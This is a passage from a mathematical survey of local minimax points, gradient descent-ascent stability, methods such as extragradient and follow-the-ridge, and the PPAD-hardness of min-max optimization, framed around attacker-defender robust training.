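which has a local minimum at x = 0 for every ε > 0. The origin is therefore a local minimax point. Near zero the term ε³|x| outweighs x², so a small move in either direction costs the defender something in proportion to its length, and curvature never becomes relevant.

Zhang and colleagues generalize this. For each direction the defender could move in, they check whether g_ε rises in proportion to the length of the move. If it does for all small ε, the direction needs no further test. If g_ε starts out flat, they call the direction critical and apply a second-order condition to it. That condition compares the attacker's effect on the defender's slope with how much the attacker's objective falls when it leaves y*, and it may involve derivatives higher than the second. When f_yy < 0, the condition reduces to S ≥ 0.

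### Global minimax points that are not local ones

In ordinary minimisation, every global minimum is also a local minimum. The same is not true of minimax points. Jin and colleagues show this with

f(x, y) = 0.2xy − cos(y)

where x is between −1 and 1 and y is between −2π and 2π. When x = 0, the attacker has two equally good choices, y = π and y = −π, and both give a loss of 1. When x is positive, the best attack is near π, and when x is negative, it is near −π. The worst-case loss therefore rises on both sides of x = 0, at an initial rate of 0.2π, or about 0.63. This makes (0, π) and (0, −π) global minimax points.

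Neither point is stationary. At (0, π) the slope of the loss in x is 0.2y = 0.63, so the defender can lower the loss by decreasing x as long as the attack stays near π. At x = −0.5, for example, the best attack near π gives a loss of only 0.69. But the move is a mistake because an attack near −π gives a loss of 1.32. The attacker would have to jump by slightly more than 2π to reach that attack, and the definition of a local minimax point allows only small replies. Every local minimax point of a smooth loss inside the allowed range is stationary, so neither of these global solutions is a local minimax point.

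The same could happen with a language model. Suppose the most robust model is a compromise between resisting two very different jailbreaks, which work equally well on it. If training only includes variants of one jailbreak, the slope will point away from the compromise, towards a model that resists that jailbreak better and the other one worse.

A global minimax point can fail to be a local minimax point even when it is stationary. Zhang and colleagues consider f(x, y) = x³y, with no limits on either variable, at the point (0, 1). Both partial derivatives are zero there. The point is a global minimax point because the loss is zero for every y when x = 0, while for any other x the attacker can make the loss arbitrarily large. It is not a local minimax point because an attacker who must stay close to y = 1 can't change the sign of y, so the defender can get a negative loss by moving to a negative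 x.

In both examples, the attacker's best reply to a tiny move by the defender is far from y*. *Calm local optimality for nonconvex-nonconcave minimax problems* (Ma, Yao and colleagues, 2023) proves that a global minimax point is also a local one if, whenever the defender moves a small distance from x*, some worst attack against its new position lies within a fixed multiple of that distance from y*. Jin and colleagues give another sufficient condition, which is that for every defender, all of the attacker's local maxima are equally good and the loss curves sharply downwards around each of them.

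### Games with no local minimax point

A continuous loss on closed, bounded sets always has a global minimax point, but it may have no local one. Jin and colleagues prove this with f(x, y) = y² − 2xy, where both variables are between −1 and 1.

For any fixed x, this loss is strictly convex in y, so the attacker's local maxima can only be at the endpoints, y = 1 and y = −1. Suppose that y = 1. The loss is then 1 − 2x, which the defender can lower by increasing x. As long as x is below 1, y = 1 remains the attacker's best nearby choice, so the attacker can't offset the defender's gain with a small change in y. Therefore, no pair with x < 1 and y = 1 is a local minimax point. At x = 1, the loss is (y − 1)² − 1, so y = 1 is now the attacker's worst choice. Decreasing y from 1 to −1 steadily raises the loss from −1 to 3. By symmetry, the defender can then lower the loss by decreasing x until it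 reaches −1, where the attacker gains by moving back to y = 1.

The global minimax points are (0, 1) and (0, −1). The worst-case loss is 1 + 2|x|, so the defender does best at x = 0, where both edges are equally good for the attacker. As in the cosine game, the defender has a reason to stay there only if the attacker can jump across the range. Allowing the attacker to reply therefore produces solutions in some games that have no local Nash equilibrium, but it doesn't guarantee a solution in every game.

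### Rival definitions

Yurii Evtushenko proposed an earlier definition in 1974, which a pair satisfies if it is a global minimax point within some neighbourhood of itself. As Jin and colleagues point out, the neighbourhood can be large, so whether a pair qualifies may depend on attacks far from y*. In the cosine game, (0, −π) qualifies if the neighbourhood includes the rival attack at π. It no longer qualifies if all attacks above zero are removed from the game, although nothing near it has changed.

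Every local minimax point satisfies Evtushenko's definition, and so does every global minimax point. The definition therefore includes the best defender in the cosine game, which the local minimax definition excludes. However, a pair can qualify even if the defender's slope is not zero or S is negative. Jin and colleagues subtract 0.03x² from the cosine loss and re-examine (0, −π), where the defender's slope is now −0.63 and S is −0.06 + 0.04 = −0.02. The point fails both conditions for a local minimax point but still satisfies Evtushenko's definition.

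Fiez, Chasnov and Ratliff proposed the differential Stackelberg equilibrium in 2019, at about the same time as Jin and colleagues' work. They set the attacker's slope to zero to find a smooth function r(x) that describes the attacker's best reply, then look for a minimum of f(x, r(x)). The resulting test uses only derivatives at the point, but r must exist and be smooth, which usually means assuming f_yy < 0. Jin and colleagues note that under this assumption the definition is equivalent to that of a strict local minimax point. It therefore excludes the solutions of the sine game, where S = 0, and of −x² + xy³, where f_yy = 0.

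### One neighbourhood for every radius

At a local minimax point, the defender's choice x* must be a local minimum of g_ε for each small ε, but the neighbourhood in which it is the minimum may shrink as ε does. Zhang and colleagues identify this possible shrinking as exactly what separates local minimax points from local Nash equilibria. They call a point uniformly local minimax if one neighbourhood works for a sequence of radii ε that shrinks to zero.

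In the game −x² + 5xy − y², the neighbourhood does shrink with the attacker's range ε. An attacker who can move only ε can raise the loss above zero after any defender move up to about 4.8ε. Beyond that, the −x² term dominates and the loss falls below zero. With ε = 0.01, for example, the defender gains by moving to x = 0.05. So x* = 0 is optimal only among defender moves within about 4.8 times the attacker's range, and the point is not uniformly local minimax.

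For continuous losses, the uniformly local minimax points are exactly the local Nash equilibria. If the neighbourhood of x* stays fixed as ε goes to zero, the attacker's possible change to y* shrinks to zero and g_ε(x) approaches f(x, y*). So x* must be at least as good as every x in the neighbourhood against the unchanged attack y*. At a local Nash equilibrium, the defender's position therefore remains locally optimal even if the attacker reacts much more slowly than the defender moves.

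### Limiting the length of the reply

Ma and colleagues define a calm local minimax point by adding to the original definition the requirement that h(δ) ≤ κδ for some fixed number κ. The attacker's replies may then be longer than the defender's moves, but by at most a factor of κ. This excludes some local minimax points. For the loss −x² + 2xy³ − y⁶, the origin is both a local and a global minimax point, but it is not calm. The attacker's best reply to a move x is its cube root, so the ratio of reply to move grows without bound as x approaches zero.

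Ma and colleagues introduce the restriction to derive conditions for losses and constraints that earlier results don't cover. It excludes few of the usual examples. Local Nash equilibria and strict local minimax points are always calm, and in smooth, unconstrained problems, any local minimax point at which f_yy < 0 is also calm.

The motivating example comes from fair classification, in which the attacker chooses how much weight to put on each category of data. Suppose the losses on two categories are x − x³ and −x³, and the attacker puts weight y on the first and 1 − y on the second. The combined loss is −x³ + xy, with y between 0 and 1. At (0, 0), the defender gains by increasing x if the weights stay fixed, so the pair is not a local Nash equilibrium. But if the attacker can raise y to δ, the loss becomes −x³ + δx, which is positive for every small positive x up to δ. The pair is therefore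 a calm local minimax point with h(δ) = δ. It is not strict, because the loss is linear in y.

### Kinks and limits

The conditions on gradients assume a smooth loss, but a ReLU unit has a kink at zero, where its slope jumps from 0 to 1. For example, two ReLU units can compute the loss f(x, y) = −|x − y|, which has a kink where x = y. If the attack stays fixed at y = 0, the defender lowers the loss at a rate of 1 by moving x away from 0 in either direction. The attacker can bring the loss back to zero by setting y equal to x. The origin is therefore a local minimax point, although the defender's slope is not zero on either side. The earlier argument for stationarity fails here because even a tiny reply by the attacker can reverse the defender's slope.

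Jiang and Chen replace gradients with directional derivatives, which measure the slope separately in each direction. They also use Clarke's generalised derivative, which takes the highest slope found arbitrarily close to the point. At the kink of −|x − y|, the ordinary slope is −1 whichever way the defender moves, but the generalised one is +1, because the loss rises towards the kink from nearby points on either side. Their first- and second-order conditions reduce to gradient conditions when the loss is smooth, and they apply them to GANs with both smooth and kinked units. Ma and colleagues cover more general constraint sets. They also give a smooth, unconstrained example in which their conditions rule out a false candidate that Jiang and Chen's allow.

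Limits on the attack change the conditions too. The worst small change to an image often alters many pixels by the full amount allowed, and the loss would keep rising if the attacker could go further, so the attacker's gradient is not zero. For closed, convex sets of choices, Zhang and colleagues replace the zero-gradient condition with the requirement that neither player can make a first-order gain by moving within the allowed set. A defender and an attack with a limit on how much each pixel can change can form a stationary point in this sense.

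In some problems, the defender's choice also determines which attacks are possible. This would happen if attacks were limited by how much they change the defender's internal activations, since those depend on its weights. Dai and Zhang extended the local minimax definition to such coupled constraints. *A Dual Method for Minimax Quadratic Programming* (2025) uses their version, in which x* is a local minimum of the worst loss over nearby attacks that satisfy the constraints. Ma and Ye (2025), in *Calm local optimality for couple-constrained minimax problems*, extend the calm definition to coupled constraints and also allow kinks. A fixed limit on pixel changes doesn't depend on the defender's weights, so it requires neither extension.

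### Which definition implies which

The table lists the implications between the definitions for a continuous loss, with counterexamples for implications that fail. The point in each counterexample is (0, 0) unless the table gives another.

| If a pair is | it is also | but it need not be | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| a global Nash equilibrium | a local Nash equilibrium and a global minimax point | strict local minimax | xy |
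| a local Nash equilibrium (equivalently, uniformly local minimax) | calm local minimax | strict local minimax | xy |
| strict local minimax (equivalently, a differential Stackelberg equilibrium with f_yy < 0) | calm local minimax | a local Nash equilibrium | −x² + 5xy − y² |
| calm local minimax | local minimax | strict, or a local Nash equilibrium | −x³ + xy, with y from 0 to 1 |
| local minimax | minimax in Evtushenko's sense, and stationary if the loss is smooth | calm | −x² + 2xy³ − y⁶ |
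| global minimax | minimax in Evtushenko's sense | stationary or local minimax | 0.2xy − cos(y), at (0, π) |
| both stationary and global minimax | minimax in Evtushenko's sense | local minimax | x³y, at (0, 1) |

A pair that is locally optimal both when the defender moves first and when the attacker moves first is always a local Nash equilibrium. Zhang and colleagues define local robust points, at which each player guards against small changes by the other, without requiring either player to move first. Every local minimax point is a local robust point, and every local robust point is stationary. For a smooth convex-concave loss, the local Nash equilibria, local minimax points and local robust points inside the allowed range are all exactly the pairs with zero gradients.

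## Which points gradient training settles at

GDA uses only gradients and does not test whether a pair is locally optimal, so it can stop at any stationary point, including one where the attacker is at a local minimum of the objective it is meant to maximize. Which of these points it settles at depends on whether it returns to the point after a small disturbance, and therefore on γ, the ratio of the attacker's speed to the defender's.

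### When a resting point is stable

Suppose training sits at a stationary point and a disturbance moves the defender by a small amount u and the attacker by a small amount v. Near the point the slopes are almost linear in u and v, so one GDA update adds η times J(u, v) to the displacement. Here J is the Jacobian, with the defender's row before the semicolon and the attacker's after it:

J = [ −f_xx/γ, −f_xy/γ ; f_yx, f_yy ]

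In certain directions, J multiplies the displacement by a number λ, called an eigenvalue. If λ is complex, the players rotate around the point. Each update multiplies the displacement by 1 + ηλ, so the displacement shrinks to zero if this factor has size below 1. For very small η, this happens when the real part of λ is negative. Jin and colleagues call the point strictly linearly stable if the factor has size below 1 for every eigenvalue. If some factor has size above 1, GDA with γ > 1, small enough steps and a random start has zero probability of converging to the point.

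With one variable per player, both real parts are negative exactly when

f_yy − f_xx/γ < 0 and f_xy² − f_xx f_yy > 0

If f_yy < 0, the second condition is equivalent to S > 0, where S is the Schur complement, the defender's curvature once the attacker's reply is taken into account. The first condition becomes γ > f_xx/f_yy, the ratio of the defender's own curvature to the attacker's. A strict local minimax point is therefore stable when the attacker is fast enough. If f_xx > 0, the threshold is negative and every γ works, but if f_xx < 0, the threshold is positive and γ must exceed it.

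In the earlier game −x² + 5xy − y², both curvatures are −2, so the threshold is 1. The table shows how the eigenvalues at the origin change with γ.

| γ | Eigenvalues | Motion with very small steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 ± 6.40i | Spirals outward |
| 1 | ± 4.58i | Circles without approaching |
| 2 | −0.5 ± 3.20i | Spirals inward |
| 10 | −0.9 ± 1.14i | Spirals inward |
| 100 | −0.112 and −1.868 | Moves in without circling |

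At γ = 1, in the limit of very small steps, the players move around ellipses on which 5x² − 4xy + 5y² is constant. With finite steps, they spiral outward. At η = 0.1, the ellipse grows by 10% in each direction at every update. At γ = 2, the origin is stable only for η below 2/21 (about 0.095), so η = 0.1 is still too large.

Gradient descent-ascent (GDA) cannot settle at this game's global minimax point when the attacker and defender learn at equal speeds, because the attacker doesn't respond quickly enough to stop the defender from gaining by moving away.

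### What a much faster attacker changes

As γ grows, the eigenvalues split into two groups. One group approaches the eigenvalues of f_yy and gives the rate at which the attacker returns to its local maximum. The other approaches the eigenvalues of −S/γ and gives the rate of the defender's slower return along the attacker's best replies. At γ = 100 in the example, these approximations are −2 and −0.105, close to the values in the table. The split follows from a lemma by Jin and colleagues, which assumes that f_yy is invertible and is restated in *Two-timescale Extragradient for Finding Local Minimax Points* (Chae, Kim and Kim, 2023).

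Both groups of eigenvalues have negative real parts only if f_yy is negative and S is positive, which is the definition of a strict local minimax point. This gives Jin and colleagues' main theorem, that every strict local minimax point is stable for all sufficiently large γ, and that any other point that stays stable for arbitrarily large γ is a stationary point where f_yy has a flat direction.

The exception matters because an attacking network built from ReLU units has such flat directions. The theorem is also local. It describes what happens once the players are close to a point, but does not guarantee that they will get close to one.

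No single γ is large enough for every loss. Jin and colleagues show this with

f(x, y) = −x² + 2xy/√γ − y²/(2γ)

Here S = 2, so the origin is a strict local minimax point. But the curvatures are −2 and −1/γ, so the threshold is 2γ, twice the ratio in use. Fiez and Ratliff (2021) worked out how large the ratio must be at a given point. Kim and Kim (2024) point out in *Double-Step Alternating Extragradient with Increasing Timescale Separation for Finding Local Minimax Points* that this calculation needs the second derivatives at a solution the developer has not found yet.

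Setting γ very high as a precaution slows the defender down. With η = 0.1 in the example, a disturbance halves in about 8 updates at γ = 10 and in about 650 at γ = 1,000. Jin and colleagues suggest viewing their limit as GDA with a ratio that rises very slowly during training.

### Stable points that are not solutions

At a fixed γ, GDA can also settle at points where the attacker is doing badly. For example, when f(x, y) = x² + 2xy + y²/2 and γ = 1, the eigenvalues at the origin are (−1 ± i√7)/2, so the origin is stable. But f_yy = 1, so the attacker is at a local minimum of the loss it is trying to maximize, and any change of attack would raise that loss. GDA stays there because when the attacker moves away, the defender's adjustment reverses the slope the attacker follows, which brings the attacker back.

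This origin is a local maximin point, meaning a local solution of the game in which the attacker moves first. With one variable per player, every strictly stable point is either a strict local minimax point or a strict local maximin point. With more variables it can be neither. Jin and colleagues add a second game in new variables:

f = x₁² + 2x₁y₁ + y₁²/2 − x₂²/2 + 2x₂y₂ − y₂²

The first three terms form the game above. The last three form a game with a strict local minimax point at the origin, which is also stable at γ = 1. The origin is stable in the combined game too, because the two halves don't interact. But the attacker could gain by changing y₁, so the origin is not a local minimax point, and the defender could gain by changing x₂, so it is not a local maximin point either. Rescaled versions of this game give the same result at any other fixed γ.

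A training run that settles at a fixed ratio may therefore have stopped at a pair with no game-theoretic meaning. A developer can test for the valley in this example by freezing the defender, nudging the attack and training it further. If the loss rises, the attack was not at a local maximum.

### Training against a near-perfect attack

A developer can solve the attacker's problem almost completely before each defender update, instead of running both players at once. At every step, some procedure finds an attack whose loss is within ε of phi(x), the worst-case loss, and the defender takes one gradient step against that attack. Jin and colleagues prove that this scheme doesn't cycle as GDA can and leads to nearly stationary points of phi.

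Stationarity needs some care here, because phi has kinks wherever one attack overtakes another as the worst. Let ℓ bound how fast the gradients of f can change. Jin and colleagues measure progress on a smoothed version of phi:

phi_s(x) = min over x′ of phi(x′) + ℓ‖x − x′‖²

If the gradient of phi_s at x has size g, then phi has a generalised slope of size at most g at some point within g/(2ℓ) of x. At a kink, the generalised slopes include every value between the slopes on either side, so the bottom of a V-shaped kink counts as stationary.

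Run the scheme for T + 1 updates with step size c/√(T+1), and pick one of the resulting defenders at random. Then the average squared gradient of phi_s is at most

2 · [phi_s(x₀) − min phi + ℓL²c²] / (c√(T+1)) + 4ℓε

where x₀ is the starting defender and L bounds the slope of f. The first term shrinks as training goes on. The term 4ℓε does not, so more training cannot make up for weak attacks. Since the bound is on the *squared* gradient, the gradient itself may remain as large as about 2√(ℓε). To make that floor ten times lower, the attacks must come a hundred times closer to the worst case.

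This scheme can find solutions to which GDA cannot converge. In the game 0.2xy − cos(y), the defender's best choice is x = 0, where the attacks y = π and y = −π are equally bad for it, but neither (0, π) nor (0, −π) is a stationary point. A near-perfect attacker switches to whichever attack is worse for the defender, which pushes the defender back towards x = 0 from either side. The defender ends up staying near x = 0, and gets closer as its steps shrink.

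If the attacker instead only refines its previous attack near π, the defender drifts left and the shortfall ε grows, reaching about 0.63 at x = −0.5. With ℓ at about 1.04, the term 4ℓε is then 2.6. The squared slope of phi never exceeds 0.45 in this game, so the theorem, though still true, no longer restricts the defender.

The result therefore depends on ε, which measures how far the attack falls short of the worst one anywhere in the allowed range, not just the worst one nearby. For a deep network, ε is usually impossible to compute. The image-classifier training of Mądry and colleagues resembles this scheme, since it restarts the attack and takes several ascent steps before each defender step, but it has no known bound on ε. A small slope in phi also doesn't imply a low loss, since in the sine game phi is flat at the highest possible loss.

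### Cycles and spurious attractors

Training may also never settle, as when GDA spirals outward in the game xy. That spiral is sensitive to the details of the method, though, because with infinitely small steps the players would move in perfect circles, and a slight change to the method can make them spiral inward. Hsieh, Mertikopoulos and Cevher (2020), in *The limits of min-max optimization algorithms*, looked for cycles that persist under such changes.

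They show that many methods, when run with noisy gradients and shrinking steps, eventually follow the same continuous motion, in which the defender moves down its gradient and the attacker moves up its own. These include GDA, the extragradient method described below, and versions in which the players take turns or one player takes several steps in a row. If the continuous motion has an attractor, meaning a set that draws in everything nearby, these methods all converge to it with high probability if they start nearby and take small enough steps. An attractor can be a loop with no stationary points on it.

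Their example adds a small term to xy:

f(x, y) = xy + ε(y²/2 − y⁴/4)

Here ε is a small constant, not an attack's shortfall. When both players move at the same speed, half their squared distance from the origin changes at the rate ε(y² − y⁴). Averaged over a circle of radius r, that rate is ε(r²/2 − 3r⁴/8), which is positive for small circles, negative for large ones and zero at r² = 4/3. The players therefore drift toward this last circle from either side and end up circling at a radius of about 1.15. The only stationary point is the origin, which repels them.

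The loss along the loop also understates how weak the defender is. With ε = 0.01, it never rises much above 0.67, but when the defender reaches x = 1.15, a fresh attack could push it to about 4.3. The best defender is x = 0, with a worst-case loss of 0.0025. Because f is a straight line in x, phi is convex, and training against near-perfect attacks would move towards that defender from any start.

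Training cycles here however fast the attacker learns, because for every γ the equations are those of the van der Pol oscillator, a standard model of self-sustaining oscillation. But a faster attacker keeps the defender within a smaller range. At γ = 100, the defender moves only about 0.12 to either side of zero, and its worst-case loss peaks at about 0.22. This may be the best result one can expect from the method, since there is no local minimax point to converge to.

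In a second example, an unstable loop surrounds a stable stationary point and drives away players who approach from outside. Hsieh and colleagues describe the point, at roughly (0.08, 0.41), as a desirable solution that existing methods are likely to miss. It is stable when both players move at the same speed, but f_yy there is about 0.37, so the attacker is at a local minimum in its own variable and the point is a local maximin point. It becomes unstable if the attacker moves more than about 1.2 times as fast as the defender. The example shows that a stable point can be hard to reach, but not that GDA misses a good defender.

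Hsieh and colleagues also ran Adam, the adaptive step-size method common in GAN training, and several methods that use second derivatives. All of them had similar trouble on the two examples. Averaging the positions visited produces a single point, but that point may not be stationary. The examples are two-variable polynomials, so they can't show whether loops of this kind occur in large-scale training, which was an open question when the paper was written.

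### Follow-the-ridge

In 2019, Wang, Zhang and Ba proposed a remedy called follow-the-ridge, which corrects the attacker's step for the defender's movement. The ridge is the set of pairs at which the attacker is at a local maximum. When the defender moves by u, this maximum moves by −f_yy⁻¹ f_yx u, the same best reply that appears in the Schur complement. The method adds this movement to the attacker's ordinary ascent step, so the attacker stays near the ridge as the defender moves.

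In the game −x² + 5xy − y² at equal speeds, the correction changes the eigenvalues at the origin from ±4.58i to −2 and −10.5, which are f_yy and −S, so training no longer circles the origin. Whenever f_yy is invertible, the corrected eigenvalues are those of f_yy and −S. With small steps, the strictly stable points are therefore the strict local minimax points, and the ratio of the two speeds doesn't need tuning.

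The correction uses second derivatives of the loss at every step and is undefined when f_yy has a flat direction. Its convergence guarantee is local, and *STAY-ON-the-Ridge* (Daskalakis, Golowich and colleagues, 2023) describes it as requiring a start very close to a solution.

### Two-timescale extragradient

The extragradient method uses only first derivatives. Both players take a trial step, compute their slopes at the trial position, then return to where they started and use those slopes to take the actual step. Each player responds to where the other is heading. In the earlier run of the game xy, GDA started at a distance of 0.707 from the origin and drifted outward. With the same start and step size, extragradient is at a distance of 0.551 after fifty updates.

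A large γ doesn't make GDA converge on the function xy. The attacker's curvature is zero there and the eigenvalues are ±i/√γ, so a faster attacker slows the outward drift but never reverses it. Chae and colleagues prove that GDA with a large γ almost surely avoids a class of local minimax points with flat directions. They reach some of these points by combining extragradient with a faster attacker.

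The analysis starts from a weaker curvature test. If a defender's move tilts the loss along one of the attacker's flat directions, the attacker can raise the loss by moving along that direction, and the defender's curvature hardly matters. The test therefore requires S to be non-negative only for the defender's other moves, with a generalised inverse in place of f_yy⁻¹. A local minimax point always passes the test if the attacker's replies are no larger than a fixed multiple of the defender's moves, as at the calm points described earlier.

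Two-timescale extragradient almost never converges to a point that fails the test, provided that γ is large enough and the remaining degeneracy meets certain conditions. Its stability at a point that passes depends on a further property of that point and on the step size, which may have to exceed some minimum. Zhang and colleagues likewise find that extragradient needs two different step sizes to converge to local minimax points, and that one of them can't be arbitrarily small. The usual practice of shrinking the steps until training stabilizes may therefore not reach these points.

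Chae and colleagues extend their result to distant starting points under the Minty condition, which requires a fixed point that the training direction never leads away from. This assumption is strong because it makes the fixed point a global Nash equilibrium, as Dong, Yao and Zhang (2026) note in *Obtaining Game-Stationary Points for Smooth Nonconvex-Nonconcave Minimax Problems via First-Order Methods*. The extension therefore doesn't apply to games that lack such an equilibrium.

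### Guarantees from distant starting points

Daskalakis and colleagues describe their method, STay-ON-the-Ridge, as the first guaranteed to converge to a local min-max equilibrium for any smooth nonconvex-nonconcave loss, from a starting point that is easy to find. Their proof relies on a topological property of the method's path, which rules out returning to an earlier position and so prevents cycles. Most convergence proofs instead show that some quantity, such as the distance to a solution, keeps falling. The method uses second derivatives, which require a lot of computation for a large network.

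The term "local min-max equilibrium" in this guarantee cannot mean a local minimax point in the sense of Jin and colleagues, because some smooth games have none. It means a point where neither player can make a first-order gain within its allowed range. The game y² − 2xy, with both variables between −1 and 1, has three such points: (0, 0), (1, 1) and (−1, −1). At each, the attacker has chosen the *least* harmful attack available. Convergence from a distant start is an advance over GDA, but a developer would still have to check what kind of point the method had found.

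Dong and colleagues find stationary points using only first derivatives. They add a penalty to the loss equal to the amount the attacker could still gain by moving, minus a term that grows with the distance moved. They then minimize the sum by ordinary gradient descent on the defender's and attacker's variables together. The penalty is zero exactly where the attacker's slope is zero, so if it is weighted heavily enough, the stationary points of the sum are also stationary points of the game. Making the slopes ten times smaller takes about a hundred times as many gradient evaluations, ignoring logarithmic factors.

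This requires the relevant region to be bounded and a regularity condition to hold. The condition holds, for example, if f_yy has no flat directions wherever the attacker's slope is zero. An attacker built from ReLU units would generally have flat directions at some of those points. The attacker need not be at a maximum either. In one of the paper's examples, a regression problem in which the attacker alters the label, the pair (0, 0) is stationary with a loss of 0, but the worst attack on the same defender causes a loss of 12.5.

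### The 2023 open problem

From a random start, gradient descent on a single loss almost surely avoids points where the loss curves downward in some direction, so when it converges, it typically converges to a local minimum. In *Is There a First-Order Method that Only Converges to Local Minimax Optima?*, Chae, Kim and Kim (2023) asked whether any first-order method has an equivalent property in min-max problems. Such a method could fail to converge on some games, as it would have to where no local minimax point exists, but it must not converge to any other point.

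Kim and Kim have come closest, with a method for points like the origin in −x² + 2xy, a local minimax point at which two-timescale extragradient is unstable. In their method the attacker computes its slope as if the defender had moved √γ times as far as it will. This damps the rotation without changing the stationary points. In their experiment the method reached the origin with γ = 20 but not with γ = 2. GDA, extragradient and a standard alternating version all failed to reach it.

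Another version avoids choosing γ in advance by letting it grow roughly as the square root of the number of updates. This version provably converges to suitable points when it starts near them, but the proof does not show that it avoids bad ones. Even the fixed-γ version reaches only points that pass the weaker curvature test. All local minimax points pass this test, but other points may pass it too. The fixed-γ version also needs conditions on the degeneracy of the second derivatives, and its guarantee from distant starting points assumes that the game, viewed from one particular solution, is shaped like a bowl for one player and a dome for the other.

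The problem therefore still appears to be open in late 2026. Dong and colleagues, writing that September, aim only for stationary points and describe even those as hard to find without extra structure.

Part of the difficulty may be how a solution is defined. In their statement of the problem, Chae and colleagues question whether games like −x² + 2xy should count as having a solution at the origin. If the attacker is limited to values between −1 and 1, a defender who moves past x = 2 has a negative worst-case loss, which is better than the zero at the origin. They suggest a stricter definition that ignores the attacker's replies along flat directions, which would exclude this point. Under that definition, a method should avoid some of the extra points that Kim and Kim worked to reach.

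## How hard it is to find even a local solution

Some games have no local minimax point. Complexity theorists, who study how the effort of solving a problem grows with its size, therefore use a weaker target, the approximate stationary point. Such a point always exists when every variable has an upper and a lower limit, but work published between 2020 and 2026 shows that finding one can be extremely slow.

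### Approximate stationary points

Suppose every variable lies between 0 and 1, so that the allowed pairs form a box. For a tolerance ε > 0, the pair (x, y) is an ε-approximate stationary point if, for every allowed x′ and y′,

−(∂f/∂x) · (x′ − x) ≤ ε and (∂f/∂y) · (y′ − y) ≤ ε

Each left-hand side is the gain a player would make by moving to x′ or y′ if its slopes stayed constant. As with the earlier stationary points on bounded sets, a variable at its limit may have a nonzero slope.

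Daskalakis, Skoulakis and Zampetakis (2020), in *The Complexity of Constrained Min-Max Optimization*, prove that such points exist by analyzing a single GDA step. If the step takes a variable outside the box, they move it back to the nearest limit. The step is then a continuous map from the box to itself, so by Brouwer's fixed-point theorem it leaves at least one point unchanged. At that point, neither player can make a first-order gain.

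They use the loss (x − y)², with one variable per player, to show that stronger solutions may not exist. The defender wants to match the attacker, and the attacker wants to be different. Every pair with x = y is stationary because both slopes are zero there, but none is a local Nash equilibrium or a local minimax point, because the attacker can raise the loss by moving away. The other pairs fail for the same reason as in the earlier game y² − 2xy: the attacker always prefers an end of its range, and the defender can then lower the loss by moving closer. The loss at the stationary pairs is 0, but the defender's best choice, x = 1/2, still has a worst-case loss of 1/4.

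A weak form of local equilibrium is still possible if each player is allowed a small gain, up to a tolerance ε, from moving. If L bounds how fast the gradients can change, a player who moves a distance δ from a stationary point gains at most Lδ²/2, which is less than ε when δ is below √(2ε/L). In the example L is 4, so for ε = 0.01 the guarantee covers moves of up to about 0.07. There is no such guarantee for moves as large as the whole box, and Daskalakis and colleagues prove that even deciding whether a solution exists is then NP-hard.

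### Why minimisation is easier

With a single player, the loss measures progress. If the slope has size g, a gradient step of the right length lowers the loss by at least g²/(2L). If the loss starts B above its minimum, training can therefore take at most 2LB/ε² such steps before the slope falls below ε. With L = B = 1 and ε = 0.01, the limit is 20,000 steps, however many variables there are. This calculation assumes the variables are unbounded, but as Bernasconi and colleagues note, order 1/ε² gradient queries are also enough when the variables are confined to a box.

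GDA can cycle because the attacker raises the loss that the defender lowers. Daskalakis and colleagues compare long paths on which each step improves the position of the player who takes it. If both players are minimising, the loss falls by a fixed amount at every step, so a long path requires a loss with a very wide range. If one is minimising and the other maximising, the rises and falls can cancel. The path can then be exponentially long while the loss keeps returning to the same few values, so the loss can't be used to tell how far along the path the players are.

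### The End-of-the-Line problem

The standard model of such a search is the End-of-the-Line problem. A network has 2^N nodes, each named by a string of N bits, and two short programs describe its connections. Given any node, one program outputs a candidate for the next node and the other outputs a candidate for the previous one. An arrow runs from u to v if the first program outputs v when given u and the second outputs u when given v. Each node then has at most one arrow in and one arrow out, so the network consists of separate lines and loops. The node named by all zeros has an arrow out but none in. The task is to find any other node where a line starts or ends.

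A solution must exist because the line from the all-zeros node cannot go on forever or loop back on itself. But following it could take nearly 2^N steps. With N = 100, that many steps would take a computer checking a billion nodes per second about 40 trillion years.

PPAD is the class of search problems that can be translated efficiently into End-of-the-Line. A problem is PPAD-hard if End-of-the-Line can be translated efficiently into it, so a fast method for that problem would give a fast method for every problem in PPAD. "Fast" means in polynomial time, so the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. A PPAD-hard problem is PPAD-complete if it is also in PPAD. For example, finding a Nash equilibrium of a two-player game is PPAD-complete when the players' interests are not exact opposites.

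Nobody has proved that PPAD problems have no fast solution. The main reason to believe they have none is that nobody has found one. Daskalakis and Papadimitriou (2011), in *Continuous Local Search*, call this kind of argument the usual circumstantial evidence in complexity theory.

### Players with joint constraints

Daskalakis and colleagues proved in 2020 that finding an approximate stationary point is PPAD-complete under joint constraints, where one player's choice can restrict the other's. Later proofs use a simpler loss, f(x, y) = F(x) · (y − x), where F assigns a direction to every point, and require x and y to stay close together. Both players then gain by moving in the direction F(x), even though their interests are opposed. They stop only where F is zero or points out of the box of allowed values, and finding such points is PPAD-hard for some choices of F.

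This argument depends on the requirement that x and y stay close. Anagnostides, Panageas and colleagues (2025), in *The Complexity of Symmetric Equilibria in Min-Max Optimization and Team Zero-Sum Games*, point out that the 2020 result holds even for losses that are linear in one player's variables, and that efficient methods exist for these losses when neither player's constraints depend on the other's choice. This is usually the case in attacker-defender training, as with a fixed limit on pixel changes.

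Anagnostides and colleagues also studied symmetric games without joint constraints. In a symmetric game, swapping the players' choices reverses the sign of the loss. They proved that finding a stationary point at which both players make the same choice is PPAD-complete. If both players start such a game at the same position and follow the same algorithm, their positions stay identical, so no training method of this kind is guaranteed to converge quickly unless all PPAD problems can be solved quickly.

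### The February 2026 proof

*The Complexity of Min-Max Optimization with Product Constraints* (Bernasconi and Castiglioni, 2026) settled the general case with independent constraints by proving that finding an ε-approximate stationary point is PPAD-hard even when each player chooses freely from its own box. The result holds for smooth losses and for values of ε that shrink only polynomially as the number of variables d grows. So no method can run in time polynomial in both d and 1/ε unless every PPAD problem can be solved in polynomial time.

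Earlier hardness proofs for equilibria often relied on imitation. One player is rewarded for choosing x close to F(y), and the other for choosing y close to x. At equilibrium, y = x and x = F(y), so x is a fixed point of F. This construction requires rewarding both players for closeness. In a min-max game, a term that rewards one player for being close to the other's choice also rewards the other player for moving away.

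Bernasconi and Castiglioni instead store information in the distance between the players' variables. They assign each node of a logic circuit some of the defender's variables and some of the attacker's. The node's value is 1 if the two sets are far apart, 0 if they are close, and undecided at some distances in between. The circuit contains loops, so its values can't be computed in order from one end to the other. Finding values that satisfy every gate is a problem called Pure-Circuit, which is PPAD-complete.

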